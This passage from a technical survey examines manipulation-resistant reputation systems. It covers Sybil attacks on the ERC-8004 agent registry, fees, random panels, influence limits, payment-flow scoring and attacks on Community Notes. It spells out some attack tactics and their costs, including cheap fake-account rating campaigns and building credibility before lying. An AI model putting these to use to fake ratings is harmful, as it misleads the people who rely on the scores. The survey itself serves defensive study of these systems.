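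Xiong and colleagues compared these prices with the payments that agents received. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the median attack. This gives only a rough idea of the incentive to attack, because an attacker would not necessarily capture that money and the figure leaves out agents with no traceable payments.

ERC-8004 warns that an unfiltered mean is open to Sybil attacks and requires the user to supply a list of reviewers to include. It leaves judging reviewers to outside services, but Xiong and colleagues report that the reviewer-reputation systems it anticipates do not exist yet.

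They also looked for signs that attacks had already happened, by flagging reviewers who appeared to share a source of funds.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Average ratings per rated agent | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Median cost of lifting an agent to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
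| Agents with a rating left after removal | 1,312 (84.2%) | 954 (22.1%) | 3,770 (13.2%) |

On BSC and Base, the share of ratings that are flagged is far above one-half, the limit that any aggregate can tolerate. Across the three blockchains, only 17.5% of rated agents have any ratings left after the flagged ones are removed, so for most agents there is no honest score for a robust average to recover.

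### How reliable the shared-funding test is

A new blockchain account needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, and somebody has to send it. The test finds who first sent funds to each reviewer, then who first funded that sender, and so on. If A first funded B, and B first funded C, the test puts B and C in the same group. It also links groups on different blockchains if they have the same funder. It ignores funding from smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain.

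The test can flag unrelated people. Customers who withdraw from the same currency exchange may all receive their first funds from one exchange account. Xiong and colleagues do not discuss this case and give no error rate. Platforms that set up accounts for their users could cause the same problem. Nookplot, for example, registered 6,975 agent identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. If a platform like this also paid its users' first fees, those users would look like a coalition. Tracing funds back several steps makes such coincidences more likely.

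It can also miss real coalitions, because an attacker can fund each account from a different source or through a smart contract. One of the clearest campaigns that Xiong and colleagues found used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts on Base. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts were never active again.

In some cases, the reviewers' behaviour supports the test's result. On the BSC blockchain, 20 reviewers with a common funder posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings there. They posted 6,295 of these within 24 hours. These reviewers seem unlikely to be independent customers, though they could be automated monitors that report what they find.

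The effect on scores is less clear. Xiong and colleagues compared scores with and without the flagged ratings for agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers. Flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BSC and 0.2 on Base. The small shift on Base could mean that many flagged reviewers there were honest, or that many unflagged ones were dishonest.

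The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the problem would remain even if the test were often wrong. If half of the flagged ratings on Base were honest, false ratings would still make up 46% of the total, close to the 50% at which the median fails.

### Proof of personhood

One reply to Douceur's argument is to provide the authority it calls for and admit each person only once. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* mentions "pseudonym parties", physical gatherings where each attendee can obtain one identity. If all the gatherings happen at the same time, nobody can attend two, which solves the problem of testing everyone simultaneously. Another proposal is the "soulbound" token, a record of someone's credentials and affiliations that the holder cannot transfer.

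These checks take time and shut out people who cannot travel or lack the right documents. They can also endanger reviewers who need anonymity, such as employees rating their employer. Whoever issues the credentials becomes a target, since a corrupt issuer can create as many identities as it likes.

After a successful check, the dishonest share is a fraction of people instead of accounts, but it doesn't fall to zero because a seller can still recruit friends or pay strangers. If each rater charges $5, the 101 dishonest ratings needed for complete control of the median of 100 honest ratings cost $505, compared with 27 cents on Base. The earlier bounds become useful again at that price.

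Software agents complicate the matter because one person may have good reasons to run hundreds of them. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each principal (the person or company behind the accounts) and grouping accounts by attested identity or shared funding. Any errors in their test carry over to the grouping by funding.

### Fees and deposits

An operator can also raise c directly by charging for accounts or ratings. Loiseau gives an entry fee as a remedy for whitewashing, in which someone cheats and then returns under a new name. Other systems require work instead of money, such as the schemes Traupman mentions that make new users solve a CAPTCHA or use computing time.

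Honest raters have to pay the fee too, and most of them gain little from rating. Controlling the median costs about the fee times the number of honest ratings, so raising the fee helps only if the fee rises by a larger factor than the number of honest ratings falls. With 100 honest raters and a fee of $1, complete control costs $101. If raising the fee to $2 leaves 40 honest raters, complete control costs only $82, and the score is also less precise.

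Distrusting new accounts until they have a record avoids charging them a fee, but it puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Friedman and Resnick found that this inefficiency is unavoidable unless pseudonyms are free but cannot be replaced, and they showed how to issue such pseudonyms with standard cryptography.

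A refundable deposit is cheaper for honest raters, because they get it back unless somebody successfully disputes the rating. Xiong and colleagues suggest such deposits for ERC-8004. Deposits require a reliable way to settle disputes, which an operator may lack for matters of taste, and honest critics may stay silent if a wealthy seller can challenge every bad review.

Deposits have a further weakness if the attacker can choose which identities to risk. In *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, Chitra, Penna and Schneider study blockchain operators who pledge deposits to secure several services. They prove that no rule for confiscating deposits can prevent both attacks in which some of the attacker's identities avoid risking their deposits and attacks in which several identities take part. The result does not cover ratings, but a coalition of raters could also keep most of its deposits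 out of a risky campaign.

Instead of charging a fee, the operator can accept ratings only from people who have paid for the item. A seller that buys its own goods to rate them still loses the platform's commission on each sale. The operator must verify the payments. ERC-8004 lets reviewers attach proof of payment but does not verify it, and on Base 92.6% of the ratings with such proof came from flagged reviewers, the same rate as among ratings without any evidence.

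### Random panels from a vetted pool

A third defense is to stop raters from choosing what they rate. The operator vets a pool of people once and draws a random panel from it for each item. If 3,000 of the 10,000 people in the pool are dishonest, a panel of 100 will have about 30 dishonest members.

The panel could contain a dishonest majority by bad luck. For a panel of s members from a pool with a dishonest share p below one half, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability to

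exp(−2s(½ − p)²).

With s = 100 and p = 0.3, the bound is exp(−8), or about 0.0003. The actual probability is lower, about nine in a million, so a site that scored a million items this way could expect about nine panels with a dishonest majority.

Smaller panels are much less safe. A panel of five from the same pool has a 16% chance of a dishonest majority. Panels also have to grow quickly as the dishonest share of the pool rises. Keeping the bound at 0.0003 takes 400 members if 40% of the pool is dishonest and 1,600 if 45% is. For every item, the operator has to recruit that many raters who have used it.

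A 30% coalition can still shift the median even though most raters are honest. But random selection keeps the dishonest share of each item's raters close to that of the pool, so the operator can use the earlier bounds with a value of ε that the coalition cannot raise by concentrating on one item.

The figures also assume that everyone answers. If all the dishonest members respond but only 43% of the honest ones do, the expected dishonest share of a panel's ratings rises from 30% to one half. The operator can narrow the gap in response rates by paying members to respond, at extra cost. It also has to keep the selection secret until the ratings are in, because a seller who learns the names can bribe 51 people instead of thousands.

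Vetting still has to prevent Sybil attacks on the pool. If one person can join under 1,000 names, the attacker again controls the 30% figure. But the operator needs to vet only enough people to fill its panels, not every rater on the site, and it can use them for many items. Vetted panels could work in some form on ERC-8004 without changing the standard, since the registry already calculates the mean for any list of reviewers the user supplies. Someone would have to vet the reviewers and pay them to rate agents they did not choose.

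## Limiting the influence of each identity

An operator that can neither vet its raters nor charge them much can still limit the damage each identity does. The total damage is then at most that limit times the number of false identities, whatever share of the raters they make up. Four designs base the limit on, respectively, a rater's past accuracy, a fixed voting weight, the results of earlier dealings, and money spent.

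### Influence that raters earn

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes the Influence Limiter, an algorithm Resnick and Sami published in 2007. It predicts how much a target user will like each item. Ratings of an item arrive one at a time, and each changes the prediction. If the target later rates the item, the operator can calculate whether each earlier rating moved the prediction towards the target's rating or away from it.

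Each rater starts with a credit of c/n, where n is the number of fake identities the operator wants to withstand and c is the total damage it will accept. Ratings that reduced the error raise the rater's credit, and ratings that increased the error lower it. Before using a new rating, the algorithm shrinks its effect until it could do no more damage than the rater's credit. Each rater can therefore do at most c/n of net damage, and n fake raters can do at most c in total. This bound holds whatever share of the raters is honest.

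A simplified example shows how fast influence grows. Let predictions run from 0 (the target dislikes the item) to 1 (the target likes it), and measure damage by squared error. With c = 1 and n = 100, a new rater has a credit of 0.01. Suppose every prediction starts at 0.5, the target likes every item, and an honest rater would move each prediction to 0.9. If the target in fact disliked an item, that move would raise the squared error from 0.25 to 0.81, so a rater needs a credit of 0.56 to make the full move.

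| Rating by this rater | Credit beforehand | Prediction after the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 3rd | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 5th | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| 7th | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 8th | 0.63 | 0.90 |

At first, each correct rating almost doubles the credit, so the number of ratings needed for full influence grows only with the logarithm of n. Planning for 10,000 fake raters instead of 100 raises that number from seven to 14. Resnick and Sami prove a general version, in which the total information that the algorithm discards from an honest rater, across all the items they rate, is at most of order log(n/c).

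In 2008 they proved that any recommender that limits n fake raters to a total damage of c must, in the worst case, discard information of order log(n/c) from each genuine rater. Their proof uses fake raters who guess at random. If 1,024 of them guess whether the target will like each item, about one will get the first ten items right by luck. An honest expert with ten correct ratings looks the same, so the recommender has to wait for a longer record before trusting either. With an unlimited number of fake raters, some guesser can match any record, so a robust recommender would have to discard everything that honest raters report.

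New raters have almost no weight, so an attacker gains nothing by whitewashing. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* describes Sporas, an older reputation system that starts newcomers at the minimum reputation for the same reason. Resnick and Sami contrast their approach with a voting rule by Wagman and Conitzer, which puts a fixed limit on each identity's effect on the outcome. A limit that rises with a rater's accuracy wastes less of the information honest raters provide.

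The guarantee covers net damage over all items, so it doesn't protect any particular one. After seven accurate ratings in the example, a rater has enough credit to push one bad item from 0.5 to 0.9. That adds 0.56 to the squared error, less than the 0.62 that the accurate ratings removed, so the target user is still better off overall. But a seller who cares about only one product may be willing to submit seven honest ratings to inflate its score.

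The algorithm also counts only the immediate effect of a rating on the prediction. In a recommender that compares users' records, a false rating can distort later predictions too, and an attacker who knows the method can work out how to cause this. Resnick and Sami leave this problem open.

The operator also needs the target user's own ratings. If a false low rating keeps an item off someone's list, that person may never try it, and in that case the operator never learns that the rating was false. A public score has no single target user, so the operator would need a trusted group whose later ratings serve as the standard for accuracy, much like the verified ratings discussed earlier.

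### A fixed pull for each rater

The quadratically regularized median, which *Robust Sparse Voting* uses, needs no record of past accuracy. It gives an item the score θ that minimises

θ²/(2W) + Σᵢ wᵢ|θ − xᵢ|,

where xᵢ is rater i's rating minus a default score, wᵢ is that rater's voting weight, and W sets how far one unit of weight can move the result. (W is 1/L in the earlier notation.) The limit on each rater follows from the slopes of the two terms.

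1. A rating above θ pulls the score up with strength wᵢ, and a rating below θ pulls it down with strength wᵢ, however far away the rating is.
2. The penalty pulls the score back towards zero, the default, with strength θ/W.
3. At the minimum, these pulls balance.
4. A new rater with weight w adds a pull of at most w. As the score moves in that direction, the penalty's opposing pull grows by 1/W per unit, and other ratings can only add to the resistance. The score therefore moves by at most wW before the pulls balance again.

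A person who changes an existing rating can move the score by up to 2wW, because the change removes the old rating's influence and can add an equal influence in the opposite direction.

The effects of several false ratings still add up, however. With the same settings as before (a default of three stars, weights of 1 and W = 0.1), the honest fours in the running example keep its score at 4 until more than 30 fives are added. Each five after the 30th raises the score by 0.1 stars, so 35 bring it to 4.5 and 40 bring it to 5. The ordinary median reaches 5 with 21 added fives, so the penalty only about doubles the price of the attack, to 11 cents at the Base blockchain's fee.

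Lowering W reduces the influence of fake accounts and honest raters by the same factor. To keep 1,000 fake accounts from moving any item by more than half a star, W has to be 0.0005. A new item then needs 4,000 ratings, all fives, to reach a score of 5, and one with 100 fives scores 3.05. The burden on honest raters grows in proportion to the number of fakes the operator plans for, whereas with the Influence Limiter it grows with the logarithm of that number. The regularized median has this drawback because it doesn't track which raters were right.

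The bound depends on total voting weight, however it is divided among accounts. Someone who splits a weight of 1 among ten accounts with 0.1 each has the same influence as before. The rule therefore works well where weight is scarce, for instance because the operator grants it only to people it has checked. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* makes the same point about limits on how often an identity may act, which are effective only if identities have a cost.

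### Learning which pairs should deal with each other

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) replaces the score with a decision about whether two parties should deal with each other. In each of T rounds, two of N identities, such as a buyer and a seller, may each accept or decline an interaction. If both accept, each receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ and reports it. Films or restaurants can be modeled as identities that always accept and always receive zero.

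Take any group of identities that follow the protocol. Its benchmark is what the members would have earned by always accepting one another and always declining everyone else. The protocol guarantees that, on average over its random choices, the group falls short of this by at most an amount of order

ρ(NT²)^(1/3).

The guarantee holds for every such group at once, so fans and critics of the same kind of film can each do nearly as well as if they had known from the start who shared their taste. Honest users may be a small minority, but the same total loss is then shared among fewer people. The theorem requires that either one side's payoff is always zero, the two sides' payoffs are equal on average, or users can pay each other to even out the payoffs.

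#### Joining and cutting

The protocol keeps a table P with the probability that each pair will interact. Every entry starts at 1, so at first everyone deals with everyone, while the Influence Limiter starts by trusting almost nobody. After each round, the protocol updates every entry:

new P = P − C × P + J × (1 − P).

The "cut" value C moves the probability towards 0, and the "join" value J moves it towards 1. If the honest group were known, the protocol could set J to 1/4 for pairs inside the group and C to 1/4 for pairs of a member and an outsider. A probability of 0.4 would then rise to 0.55 if both were members and fall to 0.3 if only one was.

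Since nobody knows the group in advance, a learning algorithm chooses J and C from the payoffs so far. The argument that this is good enough has three steps.

1. The learning algorithm's updates earn nearly as much as the best fixed rule for updating would have earned in hindsight.
2. The table changes slowly, so the same is true of one more update applied to the current table.
3. If some honest group were earning far less than its benchmark, the update "join the members and cut the outsiders" would have earned much more. The first two steps rule that out, so no honest group can be far below its benchmark.

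Let δ be the size of the learning steps. For the table to change slowly, the protocol has to keep every pair's probability above about √δ, even for pairs that have performed badly. This minimum and the slow changes together add a loss of up to order ρT√δ, while learning adds up to order ρN/δ. The two are equal when δ = (N/T)^(2/3), which gives the bound above.

Christiano also proves that no protocol can get the loss below order ρ√(NT). Suppose every payoff is a coin flip between −ρ and ρ, so that no protocol can earn anything on average. In hindsight, one can still assemble a group that did well by chance. The group starts as half the users, and each of the others is added in turn if their payoffs with the group so far were positive. This group has a benchmark of order ρ√(NT), and since the guarantee must hold for every group, the loss must be at least of that order.

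The gap between the two bounds is large. Ignoring constants, if 30% of identities are honest and their average loss per round is to stay below 0.1ρ, the proven bound requires about 37,000 rounds per identity, while a protocol that matched the lower bound would need about 1,100. Christiano thinks the upper bound can probably be lowered to that rate and estimates that, with other refinements, the number of interactions each user needs could fall from tens of thousands to hundreds. The conference version, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016), describes the protocol as reaching optimal behaviour after a constant number of interactions per user. That number does not grow with the community, but it can still be more than most buyers will ever have.

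#### What "verifiable identities" means

Christiano assumes that identities are verifiable, meaning that users can confirm that a message attributed to an account really comes from it. Digital signatures can ensure this. The assumption is much weaker than a solution to the Sybil problem, because one person can still hold a million accounts.

Every fake account raises N, and the bound becomes trivial once N reaches T. Two parties with payoffs of at most ρ in each of T rounds can never be more than 2ρT below their benchmark, and with N = T the bound is also of order ρT, so even a protocol that blocked every interaction would meet it.

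For example, suppose 10,000 honest identities take part in a million rounds. Ignoring constants, the bound allows a loss of about 0.22ρ per round. If an attacker adds 990,000 accounts, the bound rises to ρ per round, which is the largest possible payoff. At 0.27 cents each, those accounts cost about $2,700. The attacker can also raise T by staging interactions among its own accounts, which increases the total loss the bound allows.

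Christiano accepts that the bounds are too loose to discourage Sybil attacks. He suggests that newcomers could pay a refundable deposit of at least ρ before each interaction with an established user, to cover the most the other side could lose. The protocol also needs a central computation that handles one interaction at a time, and honest users can gain by understating their payoffs. It determines whether a buyer should accept a particular seller, not which of several hundred sellers is best.

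### Scores limited by money spent

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed at Circle Research to rank sellers for AI agents that buy online services from one another. The system uses money to limit each account's influence. It ignores ratings and uses only the public record of payments, on the principle that a payment to somebody else's business costs a fake account as much as a real one.

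Suppose an agent has paid $4 to a weather service and is looking for a map service. Anduin searches for other buyers who have paid both the weather service and a candidate map service. Each of these buyers forms a route from the agent to the candidate. Each payment sets the capacity of one link in a route, and the candidate's score is the largest total flow from the agent to the candidate.

If one buyer has paid each service $8 and another has paid each $1, the routes could carry $9 beyond the weather service. But the agent has paid the weather service only $4, so the score is 4. In general, this "maximum flow" score can't exceed what the agent has spent with the providers it uses, however much an attacker spends.

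Ramji and colleagues found that this cap makes many candidates tie at the top, so they added two looser versions. The summed version gives each of the other buyers a separate copy of the agent's $4, so the score is 4 + 1 = 5. The amplified version multiplies the $4 by the number of buyers who link the two services and lets them share the result, so the score is 8. Both scores can exceed what the agent has spent.

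All three scores also require an attacker who wants a score of m for its own service to pay at least m to providers that the agent already uses, no matter how many fake accounts it creates. The attacker's fake buyers can pay its service any amount, since that money comes back, but the flow has to pass through a real provider first.

#### How the versions performed

Ramji and colleagues collected records of 66.1 million payments made between 23 March and 26 August 2026 through x402, a standard that lets software pay for web services. The payments came from 162,882 buyers on 16 blockchains and totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. The researchers calculated scores from the 90 days before 21 June and tested whether the scores predicted which new provider a buyer would pay in the following 30 days. Only 813 of 136,646 buyers paid a suitable new provider in that time, and each had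 an average of 381 candidates to choose from.

They then calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to put its own service at the top, or in the top 25, of all 813 buyers' lists. These buyers had spent $41,331 in total. Collaborative filtering here means counting the buyers who have paid both the candidate and a provider that the agent uses.

| Method | Actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Share of buyers' spending | Cost of a top-25 place |
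|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11.3% | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | 10.5% | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20.0% | $554 |

The amplified version costs 23 times as much to manipulate as collaborative filtering and predicts buyers' choices about equally well. Taking logarithms of the payments raises its accuracy to 23.6%, but the attack costs in the table do not apply to that variant. The maximum-flow version has the strictest guarantee but is of little use for picking one provider, because 78% of buyers had several candidates with the same score.

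The amplified version's advantage over collaborative filtering shrinks for less ambitious attacks. Reaching the top five costs 12 times as much, and reaching the top 25 costs 11 times as much. Attacks on single buyers are also cheap. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could take first place on its list for $291, which might be a sensible marketing expense. The theorem limits the score that a given amount of spending can produce, but the amount needed to win depends on the scores of honest rivals, which are low where few other buyers share the agent's providers.

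An attacker's spending is a loss only if the money goes to someone else. Ramji and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker controls none of the providers that the agent already uses. An attacker could break this assumption by running a cheap, honest service for a while. Suppose the agent has paid that service $1. The attacker creates 100 fake buyers, and each pays $1 to the honest service and $1 to a new, bad one. The attacker keeps all of this money except about $3.40 in fees, at the average of 1.7 cents per payment. The summed and amplified versions then give the bad service a score of at least 100. Only the maximum-flow version, which predicts worst, limits the gain to the $1 that the agent really paid.

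Payments also give less information than ratings, because they record only that someone bought a service. About half of the buyer–provider pairs in the data had only one payment between them, which could mean that the buyer was disappointed or needed the service only once. The tests measured whether Anduin could predict the next purchase, not whether the buyer was satisfied with it. Anduin can't rank anything for a buyer with no past payments, because that buyer has no known providers.

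### SumUp and DSybil

SumUp applied the flow idea to votes well before Anduin applied it to payments. It starts from a trusted vote collector and a graph of which users trust which, and it counts a vote only if a flow path connects the collector to the voter. If each link carries one vote, 10,000 fake accounts that reach honest users through ten links can deliver at most ten votes. An attacker who repeatedly casts false votes also loses voting capacity. SumUp's counterpart to the assumption about known providers is that honest users are careful about whom they link to. A link costs money in Anduin, but an attacker may need only a convincing friend request to get one in SumUp.

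DSybil defends recommender systems against an unlimited number of fake identities by using each identity's past behaviour to reduce its influence, as the Influence Limiter does. Christiano notes that both rely on a user getting useful feedback from the same sources over many decisions, while his protocol also works when only a handful of people know anything about each decision. The tradeoff is that his protocol allows more damage per fake account.

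If an attacker multiplies its accounts by ten, the damage that the Influence Limiter and the regularized median allow rises up to tenfold unless the operator tightens their settings. Christiano's bound rises by a factor of at most 2.2 if the number of rounds stays the same. SumUp's limit changes only when the attacker wins more links from honest users, and Anduin's only when the attacker spends more money with providers it doesn't own.

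## Telling honest disagreement from manipulation

Robust averages, filters and short lists all work best when honest raters agree closely enough for dishonest ones to stand out, but honest raters often disagree too much for that. Suppose 85 customers give a restaurant five stars and 15 give it one. The 15 could be friends of a rival or wheelchair users who found steps at the door, and the ratings would be the same either way.

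The median of these ratings is 5. The 20% trimmed mean is also 5, because trimming discards all 15 ratings of 1. If the 1s are false, the honest mean is 5 and the plain mean of 4.4 is 0.6 too low. If the 1s are honest, the honest mean is 4.4 and both robust averages are 0.6 too high because they ignore a real minority.

Even with each rater's full record, a filter can misclassify an honest group with unusual tastes as a coalition of dishonest raters. The bounded-covariance assumption rules out such groups, but the operator can't check from the ratings whether the assumption holds.

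A short list of candidate scores for the restaurant would include both 5 and 1 if the operator set the honest share at 15% or less. But if both groups of raters are honest, neither is the one true score.

Caps on influence handle honest disagreement better when each user gets a personal score, as with the Influence Limiter, than when everyone sees a single public score. With personal scores, users with similar needs, such as wheelchair users, can earn influence with one another.

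### Weighting raters by agreement

Many reputation systems give more weight to raters who agree with others. *A Robust Reputation-Based Group Ranking System and Its Resistance to Bribery* (Saúde, Ramos and colleagues, 2020) describes one. A rater's weight is 1 minus λ times the average distance between their ratings and the items' scores, with ratings divided by the highest possible rating. The system recalculates the scores with the new weights and repeats both steps until the scores settle.

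Suppose that on every item 60 raters give five stars and 40 give one. The plain mean is 3.4. With λ = 0.9 and a proper weighted average, the majority's weight settles at 0.79 and the minority's at 0.49, and the score rises to 3.83. This undoes part of the attack if the 40 are a coalition, but moves the score away from the honest mean if they are honest.

Saúde and colleagues cluster raters with similar records and give each cluster its own score, so that smaller groups are not averaged out. In their tests on synthetic and real data, this handled spam and attacks better than existing methods. It also makes bribery less effective, because a bribed rater affects only one cluster's score. However, a coalition can join a cluster by copying its members' records.

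### How Community Notes models disagreement

Community Notes is the crowd fact-checking programme of the social network X. It began in 2021 as Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and Google now run similar programmes. Contributors write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other contributors rate each note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X makes one decision per note for all users, and shows the note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

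The model behind this rule dates from *Birdwatch* (2022). It treats the rating that rater u gives note n as a sum:

r = μ + aᵤ + qₙ + fᵤgₙ + e.

Here μ is the general level of ratings, aᵤ is the rater's leniency, qₙ is the note's quality and e is noise. fᵤ and gₙ place the rater and the note on a single axis. The algorithm infers this axis from the ratings alone, and it mostly matches left-right politics. The product of fᵤ and gₙ is positive when rater and note are on the same side, so it accounts for the support a note gets for political reasons. "Quality" therefore means appeal across the axis rather than accuracy.

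The algorithm chooses all these numbers to minimise the squared prediction error plus penalties that pull them towards zero. A note can be published if its quality is above 0.40, its position is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes further checks.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation for a single note as fitting a straight line. Each rater is a point, plotted by position on the horizontal axis and rating on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is the note's position. The line's height at the centre, minus the general level and the raters' leniency, is the note's quality. These deductions average about 0.17 each, so the line has to reach about 0.74 at the centre.

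The table compares two notes, each with 80 raters at −0.5 and 20 at +0.5. For simplicity, it ignores the penalties and assumes every rater has average leniency.

| | Helpful ratings from the 80 | Helpful ratings from the 20 | Height at the centre | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 68 | 8 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Note B | 61 | 15 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

Both notes have 76 helpful ratings out of 100, but only note B qualifies. The larger side can't push note A over the threshold by adding votes, because even with unlimited helpful ratings at −0.5, the height at the centre would stay below 0.70 and the quality below 0.36. Note A needs support from people who usually disagree with its supporters. Community Notes therefore models factions instead of treating them as outliers.

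### New accounts and fabricated diversity

A new account has few ratings, so the penalty keeps its position close to zero and the algorithm treats it as neutral. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) describes this default as both a strength and a vulnerability. Without it, estimates for inactive raters would be mostly noise, but neutral raters have the most influence on a note's estimated quality. In the example, 29 helpful ratings from neutral accounts would lift note A above 0.40, which no number of ratings from the larger side could do.

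A coalition can also build up accounts that appear to hold opposing views and then have them all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues studied this in X's public data up to January 2025, using notes less than two weeks old. Fewer than ten well-placed ratings could lift up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median quality above the threshold. They could lift up to 31.6% of all notes below the threshold, but none that the algorithm had rated clearly unhelpful. The researchers estimated the cost at about $30 a note, nearly all of it for keeping ten accounts with verified phone numbers for a month.

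These results cover only the core model. X also looks for accounts that rate together unusually often, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. After this research, it added a check that calculates a note's quality using only ratings from contributors it had asked to rate. If the result differs too much from the quality based on all ratings, X does not show the note. This check resembles a random panel. If X sampled 1% of contributors, a coalition would need about 100 times as many accounts, costing about $3,000 a note. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes, and nobody outside X has reported how well the check works in practice.

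### Simulations with known truth

On X itself, nobody knows which raters are honest or how good each note is. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* by running X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings. Their main data sets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.8 million ratings, with the same pattern of activity as the real data.

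The algorithm made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. When each of 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, it left only 1.3% of the helpful ones unpublished. With realistically sparse ratings, that share rose above 80% if raters differed widely in leniency. If the notes were highly polarised, nearly 80% of those it published were unhelpful.

Truong and colleagues then added "bad raters", who try to suppress notes that deserve publication and rate all others honestly. When about 12% of raters did this to every such note, without coordinating, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes. When about 20% of raters did this only to notes on one side of the axis, they blocked all the helpful notes on that side and barely affected the others.

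X tries to stop bad raters by removing anyone whose ratings match the algorithm's verdicts less than two thirds of the time. This worked while bad raters were rare. Once they made up around 12% of raters, they changed the verdicts themselves, so their ratings matched and the filter stopped removing them.

Honest disagreement made manipulation easier. Under the conditions most favourable to the algorithm, coordinated bad raters had to make up 19% of the population to suppress 90% of the notes they targeted. When honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate according to their side, the share needed fell to as little as 5%.

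These percentages are shares of all raters. X's data had 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 12% would be about 138,000 accounts. A coalition that wants to suppress only a few notes would need far fewer. The simulated raters also follow the algorithm's own equation, which has a single axis, and real people may be harder to model.

### A quality weight for each rater

Community Notes gives all raters equal influence on a note's quality once it has allowed for their politics. Goyal and colleagues add one number per rater, the quality sensitivity sᵤ, so that the model becomes

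r = μ + aᵤ + sᵤqₙ + fᵤgₙ + e.

A sensitivity of 1 for everyone gives the original model. Let d be what remains of a rating after subtracting the general level, the rater's leniency and the political term. A rater's sensitivity is then

s = (Σ dq + λ)/(Σ q² + λ),

summed over the notes they rated, or zero if this is negative. It is high if the rater's remaining opinions rise and fall with the notes' estimated quality. The penalty λ pulls it towards 1. With the note's position held fixed, the note's quality becomes a weighted average,

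q = Σ sd/(Σ s² + λ′),

summed over its raters, where λ′ is the penalty on quality. The algorithm alternates between the two calculations for five rounds.

Goyal and colleagues fitted the model to 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes by 412,000 raters, covering the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The median rater kept a weight of about 1, the lowest 1% had less than 0.48 and the highest 1% had more than 1.45. Sensitivity seems to be a stable trait. When they split each rater's ratings at random into two halves and measured sensitivity in each, the two measurements had a correlation of 0.41 overall and 0.89 among raters with at least 500 ratings.

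#### What they proved

The main theorem concerns an idealised case in which the operator already knows everyone's leniency, politics and true sensitivity, and errors are independent. Ignoring differences in sensitivity then multiplies the variance of the quality estimate by

1 + Var(s)/(mean of s)².

For example, if 30% of raters have a sensitivity of zero and the rest have 1, the factor is 1.43, so an equal-weight average needs 43% more ratings for the same precision. The theorem does not cover coalitions, because their errors are not independent. Goyal and colleagues describe the resistance to attack as a structural tendency against naive attackers and do not claim a guarantee.

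#### What they measured

Goyal and colleagues tested how quickly each model settles on a note's quality by comparing its estimate from the first few ratings with its estimate after later ratings had arrived. On notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, the new model needed 26 to 40% fewer ratings than the original to reach the same accuracy. They note that the test can't detect a model that converges quickly on a wrong answer, because it compares each model only with its own later estimate.

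They also simulated attacks on the real data. In one test, they replaced the ratings of up to 100,000 established raters with partisan, random or always-helpful ones. A randomly chosen honest rater had higher sensitivity than a randomly chosen attacker about 96% of the time.

The coordinated attack used 100 groups of established raters, each drawn from one side of the axis. Each group had 10, 20, 40 or 80 raters, who picked the same number of high-quality notes from the other side and rated them all "not helpful". Displacement is the average squared change in the targeted notes' quality, measured in standard deviations.

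| Raters per group | False ratings | Displacement, original model | Displacement, new model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,989 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8.2% |
| 20 | 39,958 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 28.9% |
| 40 | 159,831 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 38.8% |
| 80 | 639,325 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31.4% |

Squaring the shift exaggerates the improvement. With groups of 40, the typical shift (the square root of the displacement) falls from 0.48 to 0.38 standard deviations, a reduction of 22%. With groups of 10, it falls by only 4%. The largest attack gave each target about 108 false ratings on average, at most about 35% of the target's ratings. The attackers all came from one side, so the test did not cover coalitions that fake support from both sides.

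In a final test on synthetic ratings with known quality, the new model reduced the mean squared error from 0.194 to 0.143 when 30% of raters were bad. The test favours the new model because the bad raters had a true sensitivity of zero and did not coordinate.

### Earning weight and becoming the consensus

A patient coalition can exploit any system that rewards agreement. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could rate many notes honestly and then lie about a few. Under their formula, with their fitted λ of about 2.2, a lie may barely lower an account's sensitivity. Suppose an account with a sensitivity of 1 has honestly rated 200 notes, each with an estimated quality of 0.3 or −0.3. If it then opposes one note whose quality is 0.5, its sensitivity falls only to about 0.98.

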